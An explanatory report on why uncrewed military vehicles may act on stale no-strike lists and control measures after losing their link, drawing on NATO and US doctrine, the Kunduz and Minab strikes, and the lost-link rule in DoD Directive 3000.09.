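# How Uncrewed Military Vehicles Come to Carry Outdated Constraints, and What They Should Do When Out of Contact

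## Control measures, no-strike lists and the copy a vehicle carries

Uncrewed military vehicles are aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that operate with nobody on board. Operators steer some of them by radio throughout, while others follow a stored plan for hours at a time. Both kinds usually store a set of limits, such as areas they may not enter, places they may not strike and hours when they may use a particular block of airspace. Headquarters staff write these limits and keep changing them while the vehicle is out. The vehicle follows the last version it received, which may be out of date if the radio link has since failed.

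Suppose a strike drone takes off at 06:00 to hunt rocket launchers in the northern district of a town. Jamming cuts its link at 08:00. At 10:00 a field hospital retreating from the fighting moves into a school in the district and sends its coordinates to the drone's headquarters. Assume the approvals take only minutes, and staff add the school to the no-strike list and ban firing within 500 metres of it. At 11:00 the drone finds a launcher 200 metres from the school, but because it never received the update, nothing in its memory rules out the shot.

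The circle is a control measure, meaning a boundary, zone, line or corridor, usually with start and end times, that fixes who may move or fire where. Military manuals mostly call this a "coordination measure". NATO, in *Allied Joint Doctrine for Airspace Control* (2024), sorts these measures into seven categories, from flight corridors to limits on artillery, and warns that aircraft or shells crossing one unannounced may cause friendly fire. A control measure is also a small data record. NATO's request form for an airspace measure has fields for its shape (such as a circle, polygon, corridor or orbit), vertical extent, period of validity, controlling authority and transit instructions, and a field that marks a change or deletion. Staff publish the approved measures in the airspace control order, which follows the daily planning cycle.

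The school has an entry on the no-strike list, which names protected places, such as hospitals and schools, that forces may not attack while those places remain listed. The entry applies to the building because it is a school, whereas a control measure applies to an area of ground or air regardless of what is in it.

The drone carries a copy of the control measures and no-strike lists, either loaded before take-off or sent over the link before the link dropped. A copy is stale once it no longer matches the limits in force. Its age is the time between when the data were last correct at their source and when the vehicle acts on them, so a copy can already be very old when it is loaded.

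### Measures that forbid and measures that permit

A restrictive measure forbids an action, or allows it only after coordination. The plainest example is the no-fire area, which *Joint Airspace Control* (US Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2014) defines as an area into which a commander prohibits fires or their effects. This also rules out a hit just outside the boundary that throws fragments across it. There are two exceptions. The headquarters that set up the area can approve fires into it one mission at a time, and a commander whose force is attacked from inside it may respond with the minimum force needed for defence. Both are of little use to a drone that has lost its link, because the approval cannot reach it and the self-defence exception depends on a commander's judgement that the force needs immediate protection.

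A permissive measure lets forces fire in an area with less coordination than usual. For example, beyond a coordinated fire line but within the boundaries of the headquarters that drew it, artillery and other conventional surface-to-surface weapons may fire at any time without further coordination. This permission does not cover aircraft. The nearest equivalents for the drone are the free-fire area, where any weapon may fire without further coordination with the headquarters that set it up, and the kill box, a three-dimensional block of space that serves much the same purpose for attacks from the air.

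Permissive measures remove the need for a radio call, but the law still applies. NATO describes attacks in a kill box as staying within the law of armed conflict and the rules of engagement. Even if the invented drone had an open kill box over the whole northern district, the hospital inside it would still be off limits.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff require coordination on both sides of the fire support coordination line, with the commander who drew it for targets short of the line and with all affected commanders for targets beyond it. The line is therefore not permissive, though it is easy to mistake for one that is because its name resembles that of the coordinated fire line. In exceptional circumstances, a force that cannot coordinate may still attack beyond the line, at a higher risk of hitting its own side. US doctrine thus already tolerates some action by forces that cannot reach the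 people they ought to consult, but it is much less clear whether that tolerance should extend to a machine acting alone.

### Missed tightening and missed loosening

A vehicle carrying an outdated copy of its limits may do something that headquarters has since forbidden, or hold back from something that headquarters has since allowed.

Limits can tighten without the addition of a restrictive measure. Cancelling a kill box tightens them, because fire into that area now needs coordination, and a drone with the old copy goes on firing without it. Moving a line can tighten or loosen the limits, depending on the direction. If a coordinated fire line moves two kilometres towards the enemy, the strip between the old line and the new one closes to uncoordinated artillery fire. Moving the line back opens a strip to such fire.

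Start and end times complicate this a little, but mostly help. In NATO usage, a time slot is a period during which a restraint applies, and the restraint lapses automatically when the period ends. A vehicle with a clock can apply that kind of loosening without receiving a message. But if headquarters moves the end of a restraint from noon to 15:00 and the vehicle doesn't receive the change, the restraint still lapses on board at noon, and the vehicle misses a tightening even though it carried the original measure.

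Missing a tightening is usually the more serious error, because a strike cannot be undone. The vehicle may strike next to a hospital or kill soldiers on its own side. For example, a restrictive fire line separates two friendly forces that are moving towards each other and prohibits fire across it. A drone whose copy lacks the line may fire into soldiers who arrived after the link failed. Missing a loosening usually means that the launcher escapes and the drone brings its weapons home. That is a real loss, and a commander may have to send something else, perhaps with people in it, to do the job, but there is often another chance to strike the target.

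Holding fire under an outdated constraint is often, but not always, the safer error. NATO notes that constraints on air defences and friendly air traffic reduce losses to friendly fire but can also let enemy aircraft and missiles through unengaged. If an uncrewed interceptor holds its fire over an area where firing became permitted ten minutes ago, people on the ground may be killed. Firing wrongly is much worse than holding fire wrongly for a drone hunting launchers, but the difference is a good deal smaller for a vehicle whose job is defence.

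### Wrong at the source, slow on the way, or cut off

A copy can be outdated because the original record was already wrong, because a correct update was slow to get through, or because the link was down when the update came. Two strikes that did not involve drones illustrate all three problems.

On 28 February 2026 a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, killing 168 children and 14 teachers, according to Iranian state media. Several reports pointed to a US Tomahawk missile, but the US government had published no findings by July. The school had once shared a compound with a Revolutionary Guard base. Just Security, a law and policy journal, reports that the school was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016, the watchtowers came down, and the building gained three public entrances and a painted sports field. Target data from the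 Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the school as part of the base. Officers at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs American operations in the region, reportedly drew up coordinates from those data without checking them against current imagery.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) relays CNN's reporting that a separate surveillance tool had detected the change, but the finding never reached the database. The targeting software also carried warnings to re-verify old entries, which officials bypassed to save time, according to CNN's sources. The faulty record described a target rather than a no-strike entry, but a no-strike entry can become outdated in the same way. The law protected the school regardless of what the database held. The information in any copy of that record was at least ten years old on the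 morning of the strike, so even a perfect radio link would not have corrected it.

On 3 October 2015, a crewed AC-130 gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people, as Garamone reported in *Centcom Commander* (2016). According to CENTCOM's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, MSF had supplied the correct coordinates and staff had entered them properly in the no-strike database, but nobody included the no-strike list in the plan loaded into the aircraft's computers. An operations officer, in testimony that The Washington Times (2016) quoted, remembered seeing a piece of paper with the hospital's grid reference at least two days before the strike. The gunship left 69 minutes early to help troops under fire, too soon to load the list separately. A ground commander emailed it to the crew, but by then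 the aircraft's satellite radio had failed.

A correction can move slowly even between people who are talking to each other. In *Statement on the Kunduz MSF Hospital Investigation*, General John Campbell (2015), who commanded US forces in Afghanistan, said that a gunship began firing at 2:08 in the morning and that MSF's call reached an officer at Bagram, the operational headquarters, at 2:20. Commanders did not realize what was happening until 2:37, by which time the gunship had stopped firing.

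Campbell attributed the Kunduz strike mainly to human error and listed the loss of electronic communications as a contributing factor. The crew had mistaken the hospital for another building several hundred metres away. One minute before firing, they passed the hospital's coordinates to Bagram, where staff had the no-strike list available but did not match the coordinates to it. A list on the aircraft would have helped only if a person or software had compared the target with it.

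Still, CENTCOM (2016) announced that it now loads the no-strike database into aircraft systems in advance, to reduce reliance on communications after launch. General Joseph Votel, CENTCOM's commander, described this as a requirement, according to the Press Herald. Preloading gives an aircraft an onboard copy, which the Kunduz gunship lacked. It also creates the invented drone's problem, because a list loaded at 06:00 won't reflect a hospital's move at 10:00.

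A vehicle can detect a dead link and time how long it has lasted, but it has no comparable signal for the other two sources of staleness, a change waiting in someone's inbox and a database entry that went wrong ten years ago. When the link is up and no new messages are coming in, the vehicle cannot distinguish either case from having a correct, current copy. A rule that takes effect when the link drops therefore covers only part of the problem, though it is the part that designers can most easily build for.

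### Who picks the target

The effect of a lost link depends on how much an operator had already decided. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (US Department of Defense, 2023) defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended, once activated, to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A "specific target group" must be a particular set of objects, such as one formation of tanks, rather than any tank of a given model.

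A weapon that finds, tracks and ranks targets by itself and times its own shot can still count as semi-autonomous, as long as an operator decides which targets to engage. Even a homing missile that locks on after launch can qualify, if the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that only the chosen targets are in view when its seeker switches on.

Suppose the invented drone's operator chose one particular launcher at 07:50, and that launcher now stands near the school. The drone is then acting as a semi-autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target, though more than three hours ago and before there was a hospital. If the orders were instead to attack any launcher in the district, the drone itself selects the target at 11:00, and the onboard copy is its only substitute for the operator's knowledge of the area. The drone can hit the hospital in either case. When the link is lost,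 the semi-autonomous drone is left with an old human decision, while the autonomous one can keep selecting targets for as long as its fuel and weapons last. Some autonomous weapons have an operator who supervises and can halt an engagement. If that control runs over the link, the weapon can still fire after the link is lost, but the operator can no longer stop it.

The Department of Defense does set a limit that seems to meet the case. Both kinds of weapon must complete their engagements within a timeframe and area consistent with what commanders and operators intend, and a weapon that cannot do so must break off or get further input from an operator. With the link down, breaking off is all that remains. But the invented drone would probably never reach that point, because measured against its own copy it is in the right place at the right time. (Unarmed vehicles fall outside the directive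 altogether, although they carry stale airspace limits just the same.)

The department counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of failure and wants designers to minimise the harm from them, but it says this "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets". The drone over the northern district has a launcher in view, but its copy of the limits was last refreshed three hours ago and it cannot check whether they still hold. What should a vehicle do in that situation?

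## How a change reaches a vehicle and how long it takes

The invented drone took off at 06:00 under a plan that staff had begun about three days earlier. Staff can change a limit much faster, but an urgent change usually passes through different people and computer systems than the original plan did, and it can stall well before it reaches the radio link.

### The three days before take-off

Large US military drones normally fly under an air tasking order, which assigns air missions for a set period, usually 24 hours. According to the US Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016), detailed planning generally begins 72 hours before an order takes effect, and the whole process takes between 44 and 96 hours. The Air Force says it takes this long because ground crews have to prepare aircraft, aircrews have to plan their missions, and some airfields are far from the fighting. Because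 an order takes about three days to prepare and lasts for one, headquarters usually works on at least five at once, from the newest, which is still a set of objectives, to the oldest, whose results analysts are assessing.

The work goes through six stages. The Air Land Sea Space Application Center's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for the Theater Air-Ground System* (2024), a manual that the US services share, describes them in detail. First, the joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in the operation, sets objectives and decides how much of the air effort each will get. Hunting rocket launchers, for example, might get a fifth. In the second stage, target development, the land, sea and air commands nominate targets. A targeting team checks that hitting each one would serve the objectives and ranks the targets. The commander or a delegate then approves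 the list.

In the third stage, weapon allocation, planners choose a weapon, fuse and aim point for each target and note any concerns about harm to nearby civilians. They then match aircraft to targets. At least 36 hours before the order takes effect, each command with aircraft must tell the air commander what it can offer and what support it needs. Planners may therefore study a target's surroundings more than a day before a weapon arrives, which is long enough for a field hospital to move in.

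A production team then writes the order and sends it out, along with the airspace control order and a set of "special instructions" on matters such as rules of engagement. The team keeps a list of approved recipients and backup ways of reaching them. In the fifth stage, execution, aircraft fly and the air operations centre issues changes. The last stage, assessment, can take days or weeks while analysts work out what the strikes achieved and what else they damaged.

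A drone's limits come from several documents that staff revise at different rates. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, special instructions come in baseline, weekly and daily versions, and an airspace control plan sets general procedures for the whole operation. The airspace control order normally changes every day, and the no-strike list has no set interval. A single load can therefore mix items that staff confirmed the evening before with items that nobody has looked at for a month, and one date stamp on the whole file would not show which are which.

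Long-range aircraft based outside the region may already be in the air when staff publish the order that covers their arrival, so they need the latest draft and every update after it. An uncrewed aircraft on such a flight would take off with a draft and depend on its link for the final version.

### Changing the airspace control order between issues

The airspace control order turns control measures on and off. Staff typically publish it for one 24-hour period, often the same one that the tasking order covers, according to the US Air Force doctrine note *Control Below the Coordinating Altitude* (2023). The note has 2023 on its cover but quotes a memorandum from July 2025. Before each order, the commands collect their units' requests for airspace, settle the conflicts and forward the result by a fixed time. In the Army, each level of headquarters merges its units' requests into a plan, and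 a liaison detachment at the air operations centre receives the combined version.

If staff could change a measure only through the daily order, a change they approved at a random time would wait 12 hours on average for the next order, and up to 24. It would wait longer if it missed the deadline for requests. The circle around the school, which staff drew shortly after 10:00, would take effect at 06:00 the next morning at the earliest.

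Staff therefore amend the order between issues. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want them to post every new, modified or cancelled measure and send it to all users in a "timely manner", because late alerts can lead to friendly fire and to attacks on civil or neutral aircraft. The Joint Chiefs don't define "timely" in minutes. They mention change alerts as well as the changes themselves, a distinction that could be useful for a vehicle with a weak link, because an alert of a few bytes would be enough to mark its copy as stale even if the new file never gets through.

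A controller can act faster than either. The airspace control authority, the commander responsible for airspace across the operation, usually delegates control of particular areas to agencies such as ground radar centres and radar aircraft. Under positive control, the agency identifies, tracks and stays in contact with each aircraft, so it can direct a drone out of a block of airspace by voice or datalink before anyone has rewritten the order. Under procedural control, aircraft follow published measures instead of constant direction, but the US Air Force's *Airspace Control System* (2019) still allows an authorised agency to give instructions in real time when communications permit.

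The Air Force also requires a standing procedure for falling back from positive to procedural control if radar or communications fail, and it calls the published measures a crucial backup. This makes sense for a pilot who received the latest amendments before losing contact. The invented drone, however, has only its onboard copy of the measures. When the link fails, it loses its most current source of limits, the controller, and must rely on a copy that may be out of date.

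The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Air Operations* (2019) says planners should expect degraded communications in every phase of an operation, plan alternative routes and redundant systems, and treat poor information exchange as a risk. A second radio helps if the first one breaks, but it may not help much if an enemy is jamming both.

The power to change a measure immediately is also split between headquarters. A controller may be able to steer a drone around a block of airspace, but a no-fire area belongs to the headquarters that set it up. The airspace control plan determines which fire measures go into the airspace control order. A new no-fire area may therefore go out through artillery channels first, or only through them, and someone has to pass it on to the drone's controller.

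Much of this system may not apply to small drones. The US Air Force notes that staff usually leave them off the air tasking order unless their altitude could bring them into conflict with other aircraft. Ground forces are often responsible for airspace below the "coordinating altitude", a height at which responsibility passes from one control agency to another, and they put their own procedures in their operation orders. An amendment from the air operations centre may then have to pass through a division and a brigade to reach a platoon that carries its drone in a backpack. The Air Force lists as an open question whether loitering munitions, which circle until they find something to attack, count as unmanned aircraft or as a form of artillery fire. The answer could determine which staff must send updates to these munitions.

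### A new target without the new limits

Dynamic retasking means giving a vehicle a new task or target after the tasking order has gone out, often while the vehicle is in flight. Forces can hit a target within minutes of receiving information about it, and the US Air Force calls it a misperception that commanders must request an air strike three or four days ahead. Forces follow the same steps as for a planned strike, from finding the target and fixing its position to assessing the result, but much faster.

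The Air Land Sea Space Application Center uses "retarget" for sending an aircraft to an emerging target or giving it an updated location for a planned one, and "re-roll" for changing the type of mission, for example from attacking supply lines to supporting troops in close combat. "Retask" or "redirect" is the general term for diverting a mission to an unplanned event, such as troops coming under fire. The air commander can redirect any aircraft that the other commands have made available, and can delegate that power to mission commanders or to controllers on the ground or in the air. Redirecting aircraft that a command has kept for its own use requires approval from that command or the joint force commander. The air operations centre has to know about every redirection, even when someone else made the decision.

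A new target can reach a drone faster than the limits around it because the two travel separately. An airborne controller may send the target as a set of coordinates and a short description. The limits come from an order and a database that other people maintain, and they usually arrive as a much larger file. The controller may be unable to send that file, or may not know that the drone needs it.

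Suppose a controller redirects the drone to the southern district at 07:55, five minutes before the link fails. If the ground crew loaded only the northern district's measures, the drone arrives with a target but none of the measures that apply there. Badly designed software would treat the empty map as permission. To prevent this, the drone has to store the boundary of the area its data cover, so that it can distinguish an area without restrictions from an area without data.

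Under the multi-service manual, commanders redirecting aircraft need to check that the weapons and fuses on board suit the new target, and the air commander has to coordinate with the other commands so that their forces near the target are out of danger. For a vehicle that may lose contact, the check on weapons and fuses needs to cover the onboard data too.

While the vehicle is in contact, people can make up for data it lacks. US policy requires staff to check each dynamic target against the no-strike list, which they can do at headquarters without sending the list anywhere. But each check covers only one place at one time. If an operator picked the launcher at 07:50 and staff found nothing protected nearby, the drone would keep that target after 08:00 with no sign that it would fail the same check at 10:15.

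### How a place gets onto the no-strike list

The no-strike list has its own route, which the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (CJCSI 3160.01B, 2015), a released instruction, describes step by step. Newer versions have replaced it, including a D version from 2021, so some details may have changed.

An entry starts with a nomination. Military units, intelligence agencies, other government departments and coalition partners can nominate a site, and commands should expect other interested parties to contact them by phone, fax or email, or in person. A nomination should give the site's name, coordinates and outline and, if known, the number of people there and their working hours. Commands also encourage an estimate of how long the occupants will stay, which is useful for a field hospital. The process depends on somebody reporting the site or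 reviewing its record, so an old entry that nobody questions, like the one behind the Minab school strike, stays unchanged.

An analyst at the combatant command (the headquarters for a region, such as CENTCOM) or at a task force under it then verifies the nomination. It also goes to the intelligence organisation responsible for that category of site, under the overall supervision of the Defense Intelligence Agency. Common errors include duplicate records, mismatched identification numbers and coordinates that mark the centre of a city instead of the building. The Joint Chiefs want staff to locate protected sites as accurately as they locate targets. An entry a few hundred metres off could protect an empty field and leave a hospital exposed.

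Verification can take too long when a hospital is under threat, so the instruction lets a command list an unverified site immediately if it is at risk, then confirm its identity and location as soon as possible. The headquarters in the invented example would presumably do this, because otherwise it is hard to believe that the school could get onto the list within minutes.

The combatant commander is responsible for approving the list, though each command decides who exercises that authority internally. Staff should consult lawyers, civil affairs officers and coalition liaisons before the list is approved. For an update, reviewers can check only the additions and deletions, because the rest has already been verified.

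The command then publishes the list, mainly through the Modernized Integrated Database, the central US store of information on targets and protected sites. Commanders at each level must pass it to the units below them. Coalition partners and units without access to the database get it by web posting, email or military message. Staff can display the list as a layer on the screens they use to manage a battle. None of these steps puts the list into an aircraft, as the Kunduz strike showed.

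The instruction sets no fixed interval for updating the list of protected places. Commands must distribute the list at a rate "appropriate for the tempo of operations", and the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that delay raises the risk of unnecessary and unintended collateral damage. The imagery that analysts use to estimate collateral damage, however, should be no more than 90 days old at the time of the strike, or 180 days if the commander waives the limit and intelligence shows no sign of change nearby. According to a footnote, this doesn't imply any standard for refreshing databases.

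The instruction instead requires staff to check a target against the latest no-strike list before an attack. If everyone did this with a current list, it wouldn't matter much how often other copies were refreshed. But the check depends on access to the latest list. Once the link is down, headquarters cannot tell the drone if the answer has changed for a launcher the operator picked earlier. If the drone picks its own target, nobody at headquarters knows there is anything to check.

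The instruction also contains two exceptions that are easy to misread as exceptions to this check. They cover the paperwork for attacking listed sites that have lost their protection, for example because the enemy is storing weapons in a school. A command normally has to move such a site from the no-strike list to a target list before anyone attacks it. It can skip that step when intelligence confirms the military use and the strike is time-sensitive, or when troops are taking fire from the site. In both cases people have evidence that a protected place is serving a military purpose. A drone with an outdated copy of the list has no such evidence, and its copy may not even include the place.

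Taking a site off the list is harder than putting one on, which makes sense because leaving a hospital off is usually a worse error than listing a site that doesn't belong. Outside those exceptions, only the combatant commander, a designated representative or a higher authority can change a listed site's status, and staff must record the time and the reason. In urgent cases, the Joint Chiefs recommend a phone call to the responsible intelligence centre, followed by written confirmation and a formal database request.

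### Which vehicles a change can reach

Once a change has reached the people who control a vehicle, the remaining delay depends on the vehicle.

Some munitions take all their data before launch and have no link afterwards, so launch is the last chance to change anything on board. One example is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition that searches for radar transmitters and dives into them. The lack of a link matters far more for a munition that circles for hours than for a rocket that lands after two minutes, because few limits will change in two minutes. The circling munition spends its whole flight in the condition that the invented drone entered at 08:00. Staff can reduce the risk only before launch, by loading the data as late as possible, shortening the flight or choosing a search area where little is likely to change.

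Missiles with a datalink are easier to correct. Operators can redirect newer versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile in flight by satellite. The link doesn't need to carry a no-strike list, because headquarters staff can compare the target with the current list and send only the result, such as a new aim point. But they have to notice the conflict in time. If a missile flies for 90 minutes and a hospital reports its position 20 minutes after launch, staff have 70 minutes to add the hospital to the list, realise that a missile is heading towards it and get a message to the missile.

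The ground crew of a continuously controlled drone, such as the MQ-9 Reaper, can follow a new limit as soon as they hear of it. The drone's onboard copy of the limits hardly matters while the link holds. A unit could fly for months over good links with a poor copy and never notice, because the crew's screens show the right data. If the link fails, the drone has to rely on that copy, and the crew cannot correct it. A drone that may have to act alone therefore needs regular updates throughout the flight, even when the crew has no immediate use for them.

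Undersea vehicles are out of contact most of the time by design. Most radio signals fade quickly in seawater, so many of these vehicles surface at planned times to exchange messages by satellite. Each visit to the surface updates the vehicle's copy of its constraints. With a visit every 12 hours, a change that arrives at a random moment waits 6 hours on average and 12 at most, and a missed visit raises the maximum to 24. Six hours of silence would be alarming for a Reaper but is normal for an undersea vehicle. A lost-link rule for such a vehicle should start counting when it misses a scheduled contact, because otherwise the rule would take effect on every dive.

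### One change from hour 0 to the onboard copy

The table covers the period from the start of planning for the invented drone's mission until the school appears in a drone's memory. Hour 0 is 06:00 three days before the mission.

| Hour | Clock time | Event | Basis for the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 06:00, day 1 | Staff begin detailed planning for the order that covers the mission | Sourced: 72 hours before execution (US Air Force) |
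| 36 | 18:00, day 2 | Deadline for commands to offer aircraft and request support | Sourced: 36 hours before execution (Air Land Sea Space Application Center) |
| 60 | 18:00, day 3 | Staff publish the tasking order and the airspace control order | Illustrative |
| 72 | 06:00, day 4 | The orders take effect and the drone takes off with a fresh copy | Start of the order follows from the 72 hours; take-off time illustrative |
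| 74 | 08:00, day 4 | Jamming cuts the link, just after a last refresh | Illustrative |
| 76 | 10:00, day 4 | The hospital moves into the school and reports its position | Illustrative |
| 76 h 10 min | 10:10, day 4 | Staff list the school and publish the no-fire area | Illustrative; the shortcut for unverified sites is sourced, but no time for it |
| 77 | 11:00, day 4 | The drone finds a launcher 200 metres from the school | Illustrative |
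| 96 | 06:00, day 5 | The next orders take effect, and a drone takes off with the school in its copy | Sourced: 24-hour order; loading time illustrative |

In this version of events, the change takes 20 hours to get from the hospital's report to the drone's onboard copy. Headquarters accounts for only 10 minutes of that, and almost all of the delay comes from the drone being out of reach. If the link had worked, the onboard copy could have included the school by about 10:15, with 45 minutes to spare.

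The result depends heavily on the 10 minutes assumed for approvals, which is probably optimistic. At Kunduz, commanders took 17 minutes after MSF's call just to realise what was happening, and they had no database to update. If the approvals took 90 minutes, the school would join the list at 11:30. At 11:00, a drone with a perfect link would have an exact copy of the list in force, but that list would still leave out the hospital. Restoring the link would save the hospital only if the report, the approvals and the delivery together took less than an hour.

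Doctrine sets deadlines for the planned part of this timeline but uses only words like "timely" for the urgent part. Commands could fill that gap by measuring how long urgent changes take. They would need to log when a report came in, when someone approved the change and when each vehicle confirmed receipt, because the publication time alone reveals little about which constraints a vehicle is carrying.

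### What faster software could shorten

Software can speed up the steps in which people retype, merge or compare data. For years, for example, the Army's fire-support computers have been able to send air support requests directly to the database at the air operations centre, so nobody there has to retype them. A system for continuous planning would go further and replace daily orders with a stream of small amendments. The average wait of 12 hours for the next airspace control order would then shrink to the time needed for approval and delivery.

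It would not shorten the whole three-day cycle in the same proportion, because ground crews would still have to fuel and arm aircraft, and the aircraft would still have to fly to the area. Uncrewed vehicles have no crew on board to rest, but most of them still need people to prepare them. Approval also depends partly on judgement, so a lawyer would still need time to think about a request even if a program delivered it within a second.

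The most valuable improvement may simply be to compare every proposed target automatically with the current no-strike list. In well under a second, a computer could make the comparison that staff missed at Kunduz and raise an alarm. But the result would depend on how accurate the list is. The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that some kinds of imagery give positions too imprecise for automated tools. If the list has the wrong position for a hospital, the comparison can clear a strike that would hit it.

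Faster planning may cause a vehicle that is out of contact to miss more changes, because commanders will probably change measures more often if doing so becomes easy. If the number of changes affecting the northern district rose from 4 a day to 12, spread evenly, a drone out of contact for six hours would miss three changes on average instead of one.

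## The case for restricting a vehicle that cannot be reached

One answer is a restrictive default, under which a vehicle out of contact should do less than it could in contact. Its supporters argue that a commander who sends a drone to hunt launchers relies on what headquarters knows about the district and expects to correct the order as news comes in. When news stops reaching the drone, the order is based on increasingly outdated information, so they conclude that the drone's authority to use force should shrink.

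The reason to forbid a shot at 08:01 that was fine at 07:59 is that silence from headquarters is no longer evidence of what the commander wants. The launchers and the school in the northern district haven't changed, and neither have the drone's cameras. While the link works, headquarters can cancel the mission at any moment, so every minute without a message is some evidence that the commander still wants it to go ahead. After the link fails, the drone receives nothing even if the commander is trying to stop it.

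Better sensors would help only a little. A camera might pick out ambulances outside the school, but the vehicle can learn only from headquarters that a ceasefire began at 09:30, or which route a friendly patrol plans to take at noon.

A mild version of the rule stops the drone from picking new targets, and a stricter one stops it from firing at all.

### Bombers that turned back without an order

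During the Cold War, the US Strategic Air Command applied a very strict version of this restriction to its nuclear bombers. On a warning of attack, bombers could take off and head for the Soviet Union, but each crew had to turn back at a fixed point unless it received an order to proceed. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter defended this "fail-safe" procedure in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958). After a false warning, crews would come home even if their radios had failed, and in a real attack a few broken radios would keep only a small part of the force from its targets. If crews instead continued unless recalled, one broken radio could start a nuclear war after a false warning.

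The drone's case is harder because the drone took off with permission to fire, which a restrictive default has to withdraw in the middle of the mission. A bomber crew had no permission to attack until the order came, so silence did not change its orders. Wohlstetter's reasoning also depends on only a few radios failing, but a jammer can silence every drone over a town at once. Still, the bombers show that an air force can treat silence as a reason not to attack, even on its most important mission, if it fears a wrongful attack more than a missed one.

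### The lost-link rule in Directive 3000.09

In 2012 the Department of Defense adopted a much milder rule in Directive 3000.09, the first version of its policy on autonomy in weapons. It required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorized operator had not already selected. The department kept this wording when it later amended the directive.

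Under this rule, an operator's choice of target remains in force after the link is lost, so the hypothetical drone could still destroy a launcher that its operator picked at 07:50. The rule stops a machine from taking over a person's decision, but it doesn't stop the machine from acting on a decision that has gone out of date, which is what worries supporters of restriction most.

The rule also allowed exceptions. The department listed it among the conditions that let a weapon go through ordinary approval. A weapon outside those conditions needed the consent of three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. In principle, a company could have built a drone that began choosing its own targets when jamming started, as long as all three officials agreed both times.

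When the Department of Defense reissued the directive in 2023, it dropped the sentence, but most of the effect survives elsewhere in the text. The department still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one that engages only what an operator has selected, and makes no exception for lost communications. It also exempts these weapons from senior review only if they have no mode in which they are meant to work autonomously. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that this wording is new and clarifies that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs a review. Some defensive and non-lethal weapons are exempt. A strike drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops has an autonomous mode, even if an operator controls it most of the time.

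So such a drone needs senior approval under either version, unless the Deputy Secretary of Defense waives the review for urgent military need. The 2023 text is probably less clear, though. An engineer testing a weapon against the 2012 text would know to cut the link and watch what the weapon did next, while one using the 2023 text has to work out from the definitions that this test matters. Neither version is a ban, and as War on the Rocks points out, the directive doesn't prohibit any type of autonomous weapon.

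Since 2023, one of the exemptions from review has covered autonomous weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment such as missiles or boats, provided that an operator supervises them. Scharre notes that the old text required people to be near such a weapon so that they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. Nobody is aboard an uncrewed boat to do that, and if the link to the boat fails, the operator can no longer supervise its gun. The old lost-link sentence wouldn't have helped, because it applied only to semi-autonomous weapons.

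### Stopping when a limit runs out

The 2023 text is stricter on another point. In 2012 a weapon had to stop, or seek an operator's input, if it could not complete an engagement within the intended time. The department has since added the intended geographic area and "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". Scharre concludes that the department cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He also points out that the department softened the wording on testing and training, which once had to "ensure" that weapons behaved this way and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" of it.

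The phrase about other constraints could help when a drone's data is old. If the commander ordered the hypothetical drone to fire only while its no-strike data was less than an hour old, the age of the data would be an operational constraint like any other. From 09:00 the drone would have to stop or ask an operator, and without a link it could only stop. But the department doesn't require commanders to set such a limit, and without one, old data alone wouldn't require the drone to do either.

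The 2023 wording may already be out of date. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum gave the Secretary of Defense 90 days, until early September (NOTUS, *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*), to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that. According to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, the policy previously had no fixed revision cycle. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Secretary Pete Hegseth to ask how the department would limit the risks of any revision that sped up fielding, shortened testing or reduced human judgement over the use of force.

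Congress has also considered rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a Senate draft whose final passage is uncertain and a House version that leaves more to the Pentagon. In any new directive, the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon is the first part to check for changes affecting lost links. Since 2023 the old rule has depended mostly on that definition, so officials could weaken the rule by editing the definition without mentioning communications.

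### The argument from advocates of human involvement

Even before the latest order, critics outside the government wanted more than the directive offered. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the reissued directive an inadequate response to the risks of autonomous weapons. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, argued in *Hands on the Trigger* (April 2026) that Congress should write a minimum level of human involvement into law.

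The group concedes that lost communications are the strongest reason to give a weapon autonomy, because a weapon that needs an operator becomes useless once the enemy jams its communications. But it argues that lost communications are also a reason to withhold autonomy, because they leave nobody able to notice a mistake and stop it.

The argument draws much of its strength from the way modern targeting software fails. Older air defence systems such as Patriot and Aegis follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace an error afterwards. Machine-learning software can give wrong answers with high confidence in surroundings unlike the examples it learned from. Project Maven, the Pentagon's program for finding objects in drone and satellite imagery, started with training data from the Middle East and Afghanistan. It was of little use for following refugees in Ukraine until its developers added images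 from there. People could fix that because they were looking at the results, but nobody sees the results when a drone without a link makes the same kind of mistake. A drone is also likely to lose its link near an enemy who is setting out decoys, where a human check would be most valuable.

Some of the group's evidence weakens its own case, however. The group argues that operators under time pressure often approve whatever the machine proposes. When a Patriot battery shot down a friendly Tornado jet during the invasion of Iraq, the operator had less than ten seconds to decide. In a later Patriot accident, an officer ordered the launchers to ready status, either not knowing or not remembering that this would make them fire automatically. If operators add so little, a drone's loss of contact with its operator matters less than the group suggests.

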